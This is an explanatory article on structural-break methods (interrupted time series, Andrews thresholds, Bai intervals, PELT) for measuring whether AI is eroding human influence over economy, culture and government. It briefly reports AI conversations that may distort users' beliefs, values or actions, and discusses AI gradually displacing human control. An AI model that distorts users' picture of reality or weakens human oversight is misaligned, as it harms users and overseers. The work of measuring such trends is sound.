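# Finding where a trend bends: structural-break detection as an alternative to a fixed pre-AI reference year

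## Two ways to mark where "before AI" ends

Structural-break detection is a family of statistical methods for finding the date of a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series of measurements. Researchers who want to know whether artificial intelligence is reducing people's influence over the economy, culture or government must compare the present with some earlier period. They can choose a year in advance, usually 2019 or 2022, and treat everything up to it as "before AI". Or they can use structural-break detection to estimate, separately for each series, when its trend bends.

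The worry behind such comparisons is called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests largely because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI systems gradually fill these roles, people could lose their leverage without any sudden takeover, and perhaps without any single step that looks alarming. This argument about the future may turn out wrong, but it implies that certain quantities should move in a certain direction, and some of them are measurable.

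An *indicator of human influence* is any measured series that shows how far people, rather than AI systems, do or decide something that matters to society. The economic indicators that Kulveit and colleagues suggest include labour's share of national income, AI's share measured separately, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Their cultural indicators include the proportion of widely consumed content created by people rather than AI, and the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation (a stand-in for whether citizens can still understand it), the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security, and how well ordinary democratic mechanisms work.

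Some of these candidates have much longer records than others. Labour's share of United States output has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would stand out. Unsupervised AI spending has no comparable history. Kulveit and colleagues also concede that many of the systems they discuss lack an external reference point, so each must be compared mainly with its own past. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, find no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making. Their own proposal also needs a starting date, because it tracks over time how many people belong to "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can together settle a decision.

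### Using AI and losing influence are different things

Most existing series record how much people use AI, or the traces of that use. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to reading them as measures of lost influence. If every programmer has an AI system write all of their code, the programmers may have lost control of their work, or they may simply be getting more of what they wanted done. An adoption figure would look the same in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues leave a version of this problem open when they ask how to tell beneficial augmentation from displacement.

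The objection limits what a break can show. A sharp bend in a usage series may date a tool's arrival quite precisely without showing whether anyone's influence changed. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews, people's own reports of feeling disempowered, and tests of whether human overseers rubber-stamp an AI system's decisions. In such a test, someone secretly includes cases the overseer should flag and counts how many get through. If an organisation repeated the test every month, a bend in the results would be fairly direct evidence that human oversight had changed.

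A few researchers have begun to build series of this kind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classifies conversations between people and an AI system by their potential to distort the user's picture of reality, value judgments or actions. All three kinds became more common during the study, with the steepest rise after May 2025, and mild cases of potential reality distortion reached about 5% of interactions by November 2025. This measure is closer to the worry than a count of users, though it still captures potential rather than actual harm. The study also used only conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so a change in who leaves ratings could bend the series too.

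### A year fixed in advance, or a date estimated from the series

A *reference year* is a year or date that the analyst fixes in advance as the end of the period before AI. The usual choice is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes how the mix of occupations in the United States changed over the 33 months after that release and finds broad stability. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) uses the same month to divide a record of scientific abstracts that begins in 2015. A fixed date is easy to explain, makes studies comparable, and prevents the analyst from choosing the date that gives the most striking result.

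The alternative treats the date as unknown. A *structural break*, or change point, is a date at which the level or slope of a series changes lastingly, and a computer can look for one by trying every possible month and comparing how well each fits. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, did this with monthly submissions to arXiv, the server on which physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. He found one break in mid-2022 and another between December 2025 and February 2026, and only then compared them with the release dates of AI models. (An AI model did the data collection, the analysis and the first draft under his direction, which is a reason to want an independent replication.)

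Critics of the fixed year have three complaints. The simplest is that AI did not enter every activity at once. In Contaldi's data, the number of papers outside computer science grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, much as before, with no detectable change after ChatGPT's release. The trend bent three years after that release, once companies had released models that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examines a website that added its own AI writing feature, so the relevant date is when testing of that feature began. The full launch, about six months later, is another possible choice.

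AI also predates the chatbots. Kulveit and colleagues note that people had already delegated some choices to algorithms for product recommendation, trading and logistics. Lenders were scoring applicants by computer well before that. The study *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, which concerns an earlier generation of AI, takes its baseline from the occupations workplaces employed in 2010–12. For an indicator such as the share of reading or viewing that people choose without a recommender system, 2019 would already be well into the period "after AI".

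The pandemic also complicates the choice of a reference year. A 2019 reference year attributes the pandemic's lasting changes to the AI era, while a 2022 reference year treats a disrupted period as normal. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 138,386 students from 2016 to 2025 to test whether grades rose faster in courses that rely on take-home work, where students can use a chatbot unobserved. The estimated effect is indistinguishable from zero if the pandemic's effects had passed by the time ChatGPT arrived, and positive but small if they persisted. The paper does not choose between these assumptions, and its data provide little basis for doing so.

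The difficulty remains with a longer reference window. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) uses October 2019 to November 2022 as its "before" period and reports that its measure drifted within that window, possibly because of the pandemic trough and rebound. Starting the window in July 2021 instead removed more than half of the reference observations. Estimating the date has the same problem, since Contaldi could not separate his mid-2022 break from the recovery after the pandemic. If an analyst fixes the date at November 2022, the change may already have been under way. TechRepublic's *Study: ChatGPT Hasn't Upended the US Job Market* reports that the shift in the occupational mix measured by the Yale researchers behind the Brookings article had begun in 2021.

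### The equation for a break at a known date

Once an analyst has a date, from whichever source, the standard tool is the *interrupted time series*. This is a regression that compares the level and slope of one series before and after the date:

y = b0 + b1·t + b2·after + b3·(time since the date) + error

Here y is the value of the indicator and t counts the months from the start of the series. The term "after" equals 0 in every month before the date and 1 from the date onwards. "Time since the date" also stays at 0 beforehand and then counts 0, 1, 2 and so on. The regression estimates the four b's:

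- b0 is the level at the start of the series.
- b1 is the monthly change under the old trend.
- b2 is the *level shift*, the jump at the date itself.
- b3 is the *slope change*, the amount by which the monthly change differs from then on, so that the new slope is b1 + b3.

The error is the part of each month's value that the lines don't explain. Extending only the first two terms past the date gives the path the series would have followed had nothing happened, and the estimated effect is the distance from that path.

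At a hypothetical insurance company, human staff decide 80% of claims at month 0, and that share falls by 0.1 percentage points a month. In month 24 the company installs an AI system. If it hands a whole category of claims to the system at once, the human share immediately drops by 5 points (b2 = −5, b3 = 0). If staff instead pass a few more claims to the system each month, there is no immediate drop, but the share falls by an extra 0.5 points a month (b2 = 0, b3 = −0.5).

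| Month | Old trend continued | With a level shift | With a slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 24 | 77.6% | 72.6% | 77.6% |
| 34 | 76.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| 48 | 75.2% | 70.2% | 63.2% |

At month 34 the two stories give the same figure, so someone who looked only at that month could not tell a finished change from one that is still growing. By month 48 the two figures are 7 points apart. Even if the company had never installed the system, the average for months 24 to 47 would be 2.4 points below the average for months 0 to 23, because the share was already falling. Someone who compared only the two averages would attribute that drop to AI.

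The date matters just as much. Suppose an analyst fits the equation to months 0 to 48 of the slope-change story but fixes the break at month 12, a year too early. The regression then gives an upward jump of about 2.6 points at month 12, which never happened, and a slope change of about −0.37 instead of −0.5. The example has no noise, so the wrong date causes all of the error.

Older work may use a slightly different equation. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a tutorial by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), multiplied b3 by the time since the start of the series. Their 2020 *Corrigendum to* the tutorial replaced this with time since the date, because b2 is easy to misread in the earlier form. In the slope-change story, the earlier form would give b2 a value of +12, although the series does not jump.

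Their worked example is the kind of case the method was built for, with a cause whose date is known and good reason to expect a quick effect. Italy banned smoking in public places on 10 January 2005, and hospital admissions for acute coronary events then fell by about 11%. Lopez Bernal and colleagues ask analysts to decide before looking at the outcome whether to expect a jump, a change of slope or both, because choosing the shape from the data makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect. Choosing the date from the data carries a similar risk, so a search for an unknown date needs a stricter test than the equation alone provides.

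### Autocorrelation, placebo dates and control series

Ordinary regression assumes that each month's error is independent of the last, but in most time series it is not. If claims are unusually high in March, they will probably be high in April too. This tendency of neighbouring errors to fall in the same direction is called *autocorrelation*. Because of it, a series carries less information than its length suggests, and a run of similar months can be mistaken for a break. Contaldi measures a mild correlation of 0.21 between the errors of adjacent months and adjusts the number of months n to n × (1 − 0.21) / (1 + 0.21). His 201 months from January 2010 to September 2026 therefore carry about as much information as 131 independent months.

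A *placebo date* is a date at which the suspected cause cannot have acted. The analyst runs the same regression there to see what results the method gives when there is no effect. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) gives an example. The study tracks the visitors ChatGPT referred to a set of web pages over 47 weeks, before and after an effort to make the pages more attractive to chatbots. The regression estimated that the level of referrals jumped by a factor of 1.82, with a p-value of 0.001, which would ordinarily count as strong evidence. The study then reran the regression as if the change had happened at each candidate date in the 26 weeks before the actual one. The largest jump at a placebo date was bigger than the estimated jump at the actual date, and the p-value from this comparison was 0.16. The paper calls its result suggestive, which seems right.

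Placebo dates can also strengthen a finding. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines how long students spend on mathematics problems. Its tests with false dates from 2018 to 2021 found a small drift, with students becoming slower on problems that AI can easily solve, relative to those it cannot. After ChatGPT's release, students became relatively faster on the AI-solvable problems, so the earlier drift cannot explain the change.

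Neither method accounts for a *competing shock*, another event near the same date that could have caused the break, such as a lockdown or a rise in interest rates. To check for one, an analyst needs a *control series*, a comparable series from the same months that the competing shock would affect but the suspected cause should not. Contaldi found that the number of single-author papers rose by 70% within a year in both mathematics and condensed-matter physics, while experimental particle physics, his control, showed no such rise. A change that affected all of arXiv equally would have appeared there too. The comparison depends on the assumption that AI did not affect the control, which gets harder to defend as the tools spread. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also warn that, in routine records, a change in how an office collects or codes its data can coincide with the event under study. Such a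 *counting change* produces a break without any change in behaviour, and a control series from another office, with its own way of counting, will not reveal it.

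## How a break is found when its date is unknown: United States labour productivity

Labour productivity is the amount workers produce per hour. In the United States, its growth slowed in the early 1970s and picked up again in the mid-1990s. Nobody announced either change, so economists had to date them from the figures. This makes the series a good example of how to search for an unknown date. Labour productivity is not an indicator of human influence, since output per hour can rise whether or not people keep control of the work.

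Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, used productivity to introduce methods that econometricians had developed over the previous fifteen years, including tests for a break of unknown date and ways to estimate when it happened. He studied the manufacture of durable goods and measured productivity as the Industrial Production Index divided by average weekly labour hours. According to Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity*, a help page for the data, the series consists of monthly growth rates from March 1947 to April 2001, which makes 650 observations. The model relates each month's growth to growth in the month before:

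growth this month = a + r·(growth last month) + error

The long-run average growth rate in this model is a/(1 − r). If a and r are both 0.2, productivity grows by 0.25% a month on average. If a then falls to 0.1, the average halves. A lasting change in a or r is a structural break. The program Hansen published with the article also tests whether the typical size of the errors changed.

Because the series consists of growth rates, a change in the slope of productivity appears in it as a level shift. A level shift is the simplest kind of break to find and date, so most of the arithmetic below uses one.

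### From one date to every date

For a date known in advance, analysts use a test that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. They fit the model once to the whole series and add up the squared errors (S0). Then they fit it separately to the months before and after the date, and add up the squared errors from both fits (S1). Two fits always match the data at least as well as one, so the question is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

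F = [(S0 − S1) / k] / [S1 / (n − 2k)]

Here n is the number of observations and k is the number of parameters that may change at the date. With one parameter and a long series without a break, F exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. For a change in an average, the statistic is approximately

W = (difference between the two averages)² / [noise variance × (1/n1 + 1/n2)]

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of observations before and after the date.

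Suppose growth averages 2.4% a year for 60 quarters and 1.0% for the next 40, with quarterly noise that has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Then W is 1.4² / (6.25 × 0.0417), or about 7.5. An analyst who had chosen that break date before seeing the data could report a break with a p-value of about 0.006.

Also in 1960, Richard Quandt proposed handling an unknown break date by computing the F statistic at every admissible date and taking the largest value. S0 is the same for every date, so the date with the largest F also has the smallest S1. A single search therefore gives both the test statistic and the estimated break date.

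The largest of many statistics will tend to be high even if the series has no break. Someone who searched 70 dates and still used the threshold of 3.84 would announce false breaks far more often than one time in twenty. Neighbouring dates share almost all of their data, however, so treating them as 70 independent tests would be much too strict. Donald Andrews worked out the correct thresholds in 1993 and published a corrected table in 2003. For one parameter, with the first and last 15% of the series excluded from the search, they are:

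| Chance of a false break | Date fixed in advance | Date found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.84 | 8.68 |
| 1% | 6.63 | 12.16 |

The 1993 table put the 5% threshold slightly higher, at 8.85. The statistic grows with the square of the shift, so a break found by searching has to be about one and a half times as large to pass as one at a date fixed in advance. In the example above, 7.5 exceeds 3.84 but not 8.68, so the same data support a break at the 5% level if the analyst chose the quarter in advance, but not if the analyst found it by searching.

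*The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026) assumes that an "AI era" began in the first quarter of 2021, then uses Andrews's method to check for breaks in several correlations with GDP. The correlation between US investment in information technology and GDP fell from +0.45 to −0.12, with the estimated break in mid-2014. The test statistic was 9.69, just above the 5% threshold. Because the break came before the assumed AI era, the paper concludes that AI investment can explain only part of the change. A comparison that fixed the date at 2021 would have counted more than six years of the new pattern as part of the "before" period.

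The same paper's result for Ireland shows why the threshold matters. Of all the dates searched, the best one for a break in the correlation between data-centre electricity use and GDP was the first quarter of 2021, the same quarter in which the assumed AI era begins. This match does not confirm a break, because every search returns some best date and the statistic here was only 2.68, which would be too low even for a date fixed in advance. With 39 pairs of observations, *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* could not rule out that the correlation had stayed constant throughout.

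### Trends, short samples and the ends of the series

Hansen (2012) states in the lecture *Structural Breaks* that Andrews's thresholds require stationary explanatory variables, meaning that their statistical behaviour stays the same throughout the sample. The month counter in the interrupted time series equation fails this condition because it rises every month, so an analyst who searches for a change of slope with that equation can't use the table's threshold of 8.68. One option is to use thresholds calculated for trending data. Another is to simulate many artificial series that have the trend but no break, run the same search on each, and see how large the biggest statistic usually gets. A third is to convert the series to growth rates, as Hansen did, which removes the trend but makes the month-to-month noise more prominent.

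The thresholds also assume a long series. Hansen warns that in small samples the test finds far too many breaks, and gives the example of a regression that forecasts US GDP growth from quarterly data for 1960 to 2011. Because seven parameters may change in this regression, the 1% threshold is much higher, at 26.72. The largest statistic is 27, which gives a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then kept the explanatory variables, replaced GDP growth with random numbers whose spread matched the errors of the original regression, and repeated the whole search on many such series. About 10.6% of them produced a statistic at least as large as the real one, so the result that had seemed significant at the 1% level was not significant even at the 10% level.

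This simulation can also help when an explanatory variable has itself shifted, which may make the standard test report a break in a relationship that hasn't changed. The simulation allows for such a shift by keeping the real explanatory variables. However, Hansen's version requires errors without autocorrelation, and he notes that researchers had not studied the autocorrelated case well. Many monthly indicators have autocorrelated errors.

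*Trimming* means excluding dates near either end of the series from the search. If a proposed date leaves only four months on one side, the analyst has to estimate that side's average from those four months, and one odd month can produce a very large statistic. Hansen's lecture recommends excluding 15% at each end. This prevents the search from finding a recent break, which is often the one people most want to know about.

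The amount of trimming can change which breaks a search finds. *Working with Breakpoint Equations*, the manual for the statistics program EViews, searches Hansen's productivity data for several breaks with 5% trimming and finds two, in December 1963 and December 1994. With 15% trimming, the search could not have found the second break, because the last date it could have considered was in early 1993. Similarly, a search of Contaldi's arXiv series with 15% trimming would have stopped in early 2024 and missed the break he reports around the start of 2026.

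A narrower margin lets the search reach later dates, but the extra dates raise the threshold, and the estimate then depends on fewer months after the break. An analyst should choose the margin before searching, because otherwise they could keep narrowing it until a break appeared.

### What the dates in the productivity series mean

The software company behind EViews estimated its two dates from Hansen's data, using its own settings (up to five breaks and a 10% significance level for each test). The later date fits the usual account, in which productivity growth recovered in the mid-1990s, and economists have cited Hansen's article as evidence for that recovery. The earlier date, December 1963, is more surprising because most accounts put the great slowdown ten years later, after the oil shock of 1973.

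The dates might differ for at least two reasons. First, durable manufacturing is only one part of the economy, and its history may not match that of the whole. Second, the model lets both a and r change at a break, so a break could mean that one month's growth became a better or worse guide to the next month's, without much change in average growth. To tell whether productivity slowed in December 1963, one has to compare the estimated averages before and after the break.

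*Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018) does find a date close to the oil shock. It examines post-war US growth over 284 quarters, from 1947 to 2018, and its preferred estimator dates the break to the first quarter of 1973, which the paper links to the productivity slowdown. Hansen's GDP regression, which starts in 1960 and has different explanatory variables, gives the fourth quarter of 1980. These estimates don't necessarily contradict each other, because the models allow different things to change. Any claim to have found "the break" in US growth therefore needs to state the series, period and model used.

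A graph of the squared error at every candidate date gives a rough idea of how far to trust the estimated break date. In the GDP regression, Hansen found no clear minimum, so many dates fit almost as well as the best one. He describes this as consistent with a weak break or none. He also searched for a break in the variance of GDP growth, which measures how much growth varies from quarter to quarter. That graph had a sharp V shape with its lowest point in late 1983. The variance fell from 14.8 before the break to 4.9 after it, a change economists call the Great Moderation.

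### How precisely a break can be dated

Finding strong evidence that a series changed is different from knowing when it changed. Jushan Bai derived a confidence interval for the date in 1997. For a level shift with independent errors, the interval is

estimated date ± c × (noise variance) / (shift)²

The multiplier c depends on the required confidence. Hansen's lecture gives 4.7 for 80%, 7.7 for 90% and 11.0 for 95%. If the shift is expressed in standard deviations of the noise, the interval extends this many observations on each side of the estimate:

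| Size of the shift | 80% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 18.8 | 30.8 | 44.0 |
| One standard deviation | 4.7 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Two standard deviations | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Analysts round the interval outwards to whole observations. In monthly data, a shift of one standard deviation can therefore be dated to within about 12 months either way, and a shift of two standard deviations to within about 3 months. Halving the shift makes the interval four times as wide.

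The length of the series doesn't appear in the formula. A longer record makes it easier to establish that a break happened and improves the estimates of the averages before and after it. But an observation from ten years before the break is almost no help in deciding whether the change came in March or in June. Only the months near the break can settle that, and a longer record doesn't add more of them.

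More frequent measurement also does little to narrow the interval for the break date. If an analyst replaces monthly averages with weekly ones and the noise is independent from week to week, each weekly figure covers about a quarter as much time, so its variance is about four times as large. The interval becomes roughly 44 weeks instead of 11 months, which is nearly the same length of time.

Autocorrelation widens the interval further. Even the mild autocorrelation in Contaldi's data makes the relevant noise variance about 1.5 times as large, so the date of a one-standard-deviation shift is uncertain by about 17 months on each side instead of 11. For a break estimated at November 2022, the interval would run from mid-2021 to the spring of 2024. That period includes ChatGPT's release, but also the later stages of the pandemic and the 2022 rise in interest rates.

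The uncertainty can be much larger for productivity. *Equivariant Variance Estimation for Multiple Change-point Model* (2021) estimates that the noise in quarterly US productivity growth from 1987 to 2019 had a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points for all businesses outside farming, apparently at annual rates. If annual trend growth changed by one percentage point, a major change for an economy, Bai's 95% interval would extend 71 quarters, or almost 18 years, on each side. The full interval would be longer than the 33-year record. A change of two points would narrow it to about four and a half years on each side.

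The same paper shows that ignoring possible breaks can inflate the estimate of the noise. In durable manufacturing, the ordinary standard deviation of productivity growth is 5.2 points, but the paper's method, which allows for possible breaks, gives 3.6. The ordinary calculation counts the difference between the old and new averages as noise. Because the interval's width depends on the variance, using 5.2 instead of 3.6 would roughly double it.

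Bai's formula also understates the uncertainty when a break is small. It assumes that the estimate is reasonably close to the true date, but with a small break the search sometimes picks a chance run of high or low months far away. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller showed that intervals of this kind then contain the true date less often than their stated confidence level implies. In their alternative method, the analyst splits the series at each possible date in turn and tests for signs of a remaining break elsewhere. If the test finds none, the date is kept as plausible.

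The two methods can give very different intervals. For the GDP regression, Hansen reports that Bai's 90% interval runs from the second quarter of 1979 to the second quarter of 1982. Elliott and Müller's runs from the second quarter of 1981 to the second quarter of 2011, which covers 30 years and does not include the estimated date in late 1980. Even for the sharp fall in variance, Bai's interval is two quarters long and Elliott and Müller's is 13 years. Hansen considers it unclear whether the wider intervals are too wide, and recommends calculating both. That seems sensible for indicators of human influence, where the early effects of AI may well be small. If the two intervals disagree this much, an analyst should not base an argument on the estimated month.

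### Dividing a series at several dates

A search for one break can mislead when there are two. Suppose a lockdown pushes an indicator from 50 to 60 for a year, after which it returns to 50. Wherever the analyst splits the series, one side will mix high and low months, and the difference between the two averages will be smaller than the actual 10-point change. An indicator that fell during the pandemic, recovered, and then fell again because of AI would have at least three breaks.

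One solution, often called binary segmentation, is to find the best single break, split the series there, and search each part again. Hansen's lecture explains that with two real breaks and enough data, the first search will find one of them. The analyst can then find the other and re-estimate the first, taking the second into account. This method is fast, but a poor first split can affect every later step.

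Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method that considers all the breaks together. It looks for the division of the series into segments that leaves the smallest total squared error. Checking every division separately would take a long time, since there are almost 1.3 million ways to place three breaks in 200 months. But those divisions reuse the same segments, and there are only 20,100 possible segments. A computer can calculate the squared error of each segment once and then build up the answer:

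best error with m breaks up to month t = smallest value, over every possible last break s, of [best error with m − 1 breaks up to month s + error of the segment from s + 1 to t]

The computer starts with no breaks, uses those results to find the best division with one break, uses those to find the best with two, and so on. This method, called dynamic programming, finds the best possible division for the chosen number of breaks. Fixing each break before looking for the next doesn't guarantee this.

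The analyst must also set a minimum segment length, which serves the same purpose as trimming in a search for one break. Without a minimum, the method could treat a single unusual month as its own segment. With a minimum of 15% of a 200-month series, each segment must last at least 30 months, so the method could not isolate a six-month lockdown. The analyst would have to add a separate term for those months or accept that they will distort the segments around them.

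### The number of breaks is partly the analyst's choice

Another break never makes the fit worse, so squared error alone can't determine how many breaks there are. Bai and Perron test for one break against none, then for two against one, and continue until an extra break no longer passes. An information criterion instead adds a charge for every extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion, for example, selects the division with the lowest value of

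n × ln(squared error / n) + (number of parameters) × ln(n)

Each extra level shift in a 200-month series adds a new average and a new date to estimate. If both count as parameters, the shift has to cut the remaining squared error by about 5% to be worth including.

A related approach minimises the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each break. PELT ("pruned exact linear time") is a popular algorithm for this. It saves time by discarding candidate dates once they provably can no longer be the last break in the best division, and it still finds the exact optimum for a given penalty. The number of breaks it finds depends on the penalty, which the analyst has to choose.

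Published dates can depend heavily on this choice. *Oracle Efficient Estimation of Structural Breaks in Cointegrating Regressions* (2020) applied four methods to the long-run relation between money demand and income in the United States. A method limited to one break put it in June 2008, although its test was not significant. A second, which allows two breaks, selected January 1992 and June 2008. A third allowed up to five and found five. The paper's own method also allowed up to five but kept only three, in July 1992, December 2005 and November 2015, and no other method found the last of these. Three of the four methods found a break in the first seven months of 1992, so that break may reflect a real feature of the data.

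The effect is even clearer in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, a study of how teachers and students discuss AI. Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected about 270,000 posts and comments about AI, written between November 2022 and April 2026, from 26 education communities on Reddit. They sorted these into 17 themes, such as false accusations of cheating and the redesign of exams, and calculated each theme's share of the discussion in every month. They then searched for dates when the whole mix of themes changed.

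PELT found no break with any of the penalties they tried. Dynamic programming, which returns as many breaks as the analyst requests, gave these dates:

| Breaks requested | Dates returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | July 2024 |
| 2 | September 2023, July 2024 |
| 3 | September 2023, July 2024, December 2024 |
| 4 | April 2023, September 2023, July 2024, December 2024 |
| 5 | April 2023, September 2023, February 2024, July 2024, December 2024 |

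Binary segmentation produced the same dates. Yüce and colleagues chose two breaks because the third seemed to reflect a one-semester rise in posts about enforcing rules against cheating. They describe the three periods as a crisis over detecting AI writing, a surge in enforcement, and a turn towards practical use. The share of posts about enforcement averaged 8.8% in the first period and 12.5% in the second. Yüce and colleagues interpret PELT's result as evidence that the discussion changed gradually.

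That interpretation puts too much weight on PELT's result. PELT keeps a break only if it reduces the squared error by more than the penalty, and the size of the squared error depends on the units. Suppose a series averages 80% for 24 months and 75% for the next 24. A break in the middle reduces the squared error by 5² × 12 = 300 if the figures are percentages, but by only 0.05² × 12 = 0.03 if they are fractions. With a penalty of 5, PELT would keep the break if the data were in percentages and reject it if they were in fractions.

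Yüce and colleagues describe their data as proportions and report penalties from 5 to 50 for the squared-error version. Even if all 17 shares had been five percentage points from their averages in all 42 months, the squared deviations would total only about 1.8. If the shares were entered as fractions, no pattern of that size could have overcome even the lowest penalty, 5, however abrupt the change. They also report no break using a different measure of error, but give only an "equivalent range" of penalties for it. The null result is therefore little evidence that the change was gradual.

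The agreement between the other two methods is also weaker support than it seems, since both minimise the same error and had to return the number of breaks requested. July 2024 is the best date for a single break, but this alone doesn't establish that anything changed then. The dates also match the academic calendar suspiciously well: September is the start of the school year, July is the summer holiday and December is exam season. With only three and a half years of data, it is hard to separate a lasting change from seasonal variation. And since the series starts in the month of ChatGPT's release, none of these dates can mark the end of a pre-AI period.

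A simulation would be more informative than choosing between these settings. The analyst could generate artificial series with the same noise, seasonality and autocorrelation but no break, search each for one break, and record how much the best break reduces the error. If a break in July 2024 reduced the error in the real series by more than the best break did in 95% of the artificial ones, the analyst would have a reason to take the date seriously.

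### When to treat a famous date as known

Economists were arguing about whether to fix break dates in advance or estimate them long before chatbots existed. The dispute began with a question about whether economic shocks are permanent. If output follows a fixed trend, it falls below the trend in a recession and later returns to it. If output follows a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step, so output has no tendency to make up the loss. Such a series has a *unit root*. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser found evidence of unit roots in 13 of the long annual United States records they examined.

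In 1989 Perron objected that a trend with a single break can look like a random walk. If output grows steadily, drops in one year and then grows steadily from the lower level, a test that allows only one straight trend will indicate that shocks are permanent. He therefore allowed a break at the Great Crash of 1929, or at the 1973 oil shock for post-war data, and rejected the unit root for most of the series. On this account, all shocks except one or two major events were temporary.

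Perron treated the two dates as known because he considered the crash and the oil shock external to the process he was modelling and too large to count as ordinary fluctuations. He could have chosen both dates from the historical record without looking at his data.

Eric Zivot and Andrews replied in 1992 that the dates were not really independent of the data. Economists single out 1929 partly because output collapsed after it, and that collapse is visible in the series Perron tested. In effect, someone had already searched for the most dramatic date, and the test should allow for that. Zivot and Andrews used a computer to find the date in each series most favourable to a broken trend, and compared the result with thresholds that account for the search. Several of Perron's rejections no longer held. Cheung (1994), summarising the debate, writes that Perron's approach is biased towards finding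 a break because it ignores the effect of assuming that the date is known. Later tests that allowed two estimated breaks in each series instead of one found more evidence against unit roots than Zivot and Andrews had, but less than Perron had.

Both arguments have merit, and which one applies depends on how the analyst chose the date. OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022 was unrelated to, for example, the share of insurance claims that people decide. An analyst who commits to that month before seeing the claims data can use the lower threshold of 3.84. If the analyst first noticed a bend on a graph near the end of 2022 and then chose ChatGPT's release as the explanation, Zivot and Andrews's objection fully applies. It also applies if the analyst kept the same date throughout but examined thirty indicators and reported only the few that bend at the right time.

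The dispute also matters for the search because a random walk drifts up and down for long periods even without a break. A search for level shifts will readily divide it into segments with different averages. An analyst needs to check whether the series tends to return to a level or trend before reporting such segments as breaks.

An analyst can also search a limited range of dates instead of fixing one date or searching all of them. Andrews's thresholds depend on how much of the series the search covers, and they fall towards 3.84 as the range shrinks to a single date. For example, an analyst with a monthly series from January 2015 to September 2026 might not know the exact month of a break but have reasons, stated in advance, to expect any effect of AI between November 2022 and December 2024. The search can then cover only those 26 months, which lowers the 5% threshold from 8.7 to roughly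 7.

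## What short, noisy series can and cannot reveal

Many indicators of human influence appear only once a year. By October 2026, such a series contains just three complete years since ChatGPT's release, and every figure includes noise. A test may therefore find no bend because nothing changed or because the change was too small to detect. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a break of a given size when one exists. The *smallest detectable change* is the smallest break that a design can detect with a stated power, usually 80%.

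### How large a bend has to be

Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example reports the human share of its claims decisions once a year for 12 years. The trend bends after the ninth year, and the analyst knows this date in advance. The yearly errors around the trend are independent, with a standard deviation of s. If there is no jump, the analyst can leave b2 out of the interrupted time series equation and fit two lines that meet at the ninth point.

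The precision of b3 depends on how well the regression can tell a bend from a steady trend. The "time since the date" column contains nine zeros followed by 1, 2 and 3. A single straight line through those 12 numbers would already follow part of the rise, and only the part it misses helps to identify a bend. The squared gaps between the numbers and that line add up to 5.12, so the standard error of the slope change is

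s / √5.12 = 0.44s a year

For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true change must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.2s a year. The first 1.96 standard errors reach the significance threshold, and the other 0.84 ensures that four estimates in five land beyond it. With only 12 points, the analyst must also estimate s from the same data, which raises the required change to about 1.4s a year.

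If the human share varies around its trend by one percentage point, the decline has to steepen by 1.2 to 1.4 points a year for this test to detect the change reliably. By the twelfth year, the share would be about four points below its old path. An extra loss of half a point a year would add up to five points over a decade, but the test would detect it only about one time in six. When it did, the estimate would be at least twice the true size, because no estimate smaller than 1.0 points a year reaches significance here.

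Allowing for a jump weakens the test further, raising the standard error to 0.72s, because the new slope then depends on only three points. Analysts can avoid this loss of precision if they ruled out a jump in advance for good reason.

Now suppose the company publishes monthly figures for the same 12 years, with the bend after month 108 of 144. If the monthly errors are independent and have a standard deviation of m, the standard error of the slope change is about 0.15m a year. Autocorrelation of 0.6 roughly doubles it. The smallest detectable changes, per year, are:

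| Series | If the lines meet | If the series may jump |
|---|---|---|
| 12 annual points | 1.2s to 1.4s | 2.0s to 2.3s |
| 144 monthly points, independent errors | 0.4m | 0.55m |
| 144 monthly points, autocorrelation of 0.6 | 0.8m | 1.1m |

### Why monthly data help less than the count suggests

The monthly rows look far better largely because s and m are different quantities. Averaging 12 independent months divides their standard deviation by √12, so an annual average has noise of only 0.29m. If the analyst turned the same 144 months into 12 annual averages, the standard error of the slope change would rise only from 0.146m to 0.150m. (The annual standard error is 0.52s here rather than 0.44s, because an annual average is centred on the middle of the year and the bend comes six months later.) The monthly series also gives a better estimate of the noise, which lowers the smallest detectable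 change from about 0.47m to 0.41m, an improvement of about an eighth from twelve times as many points.

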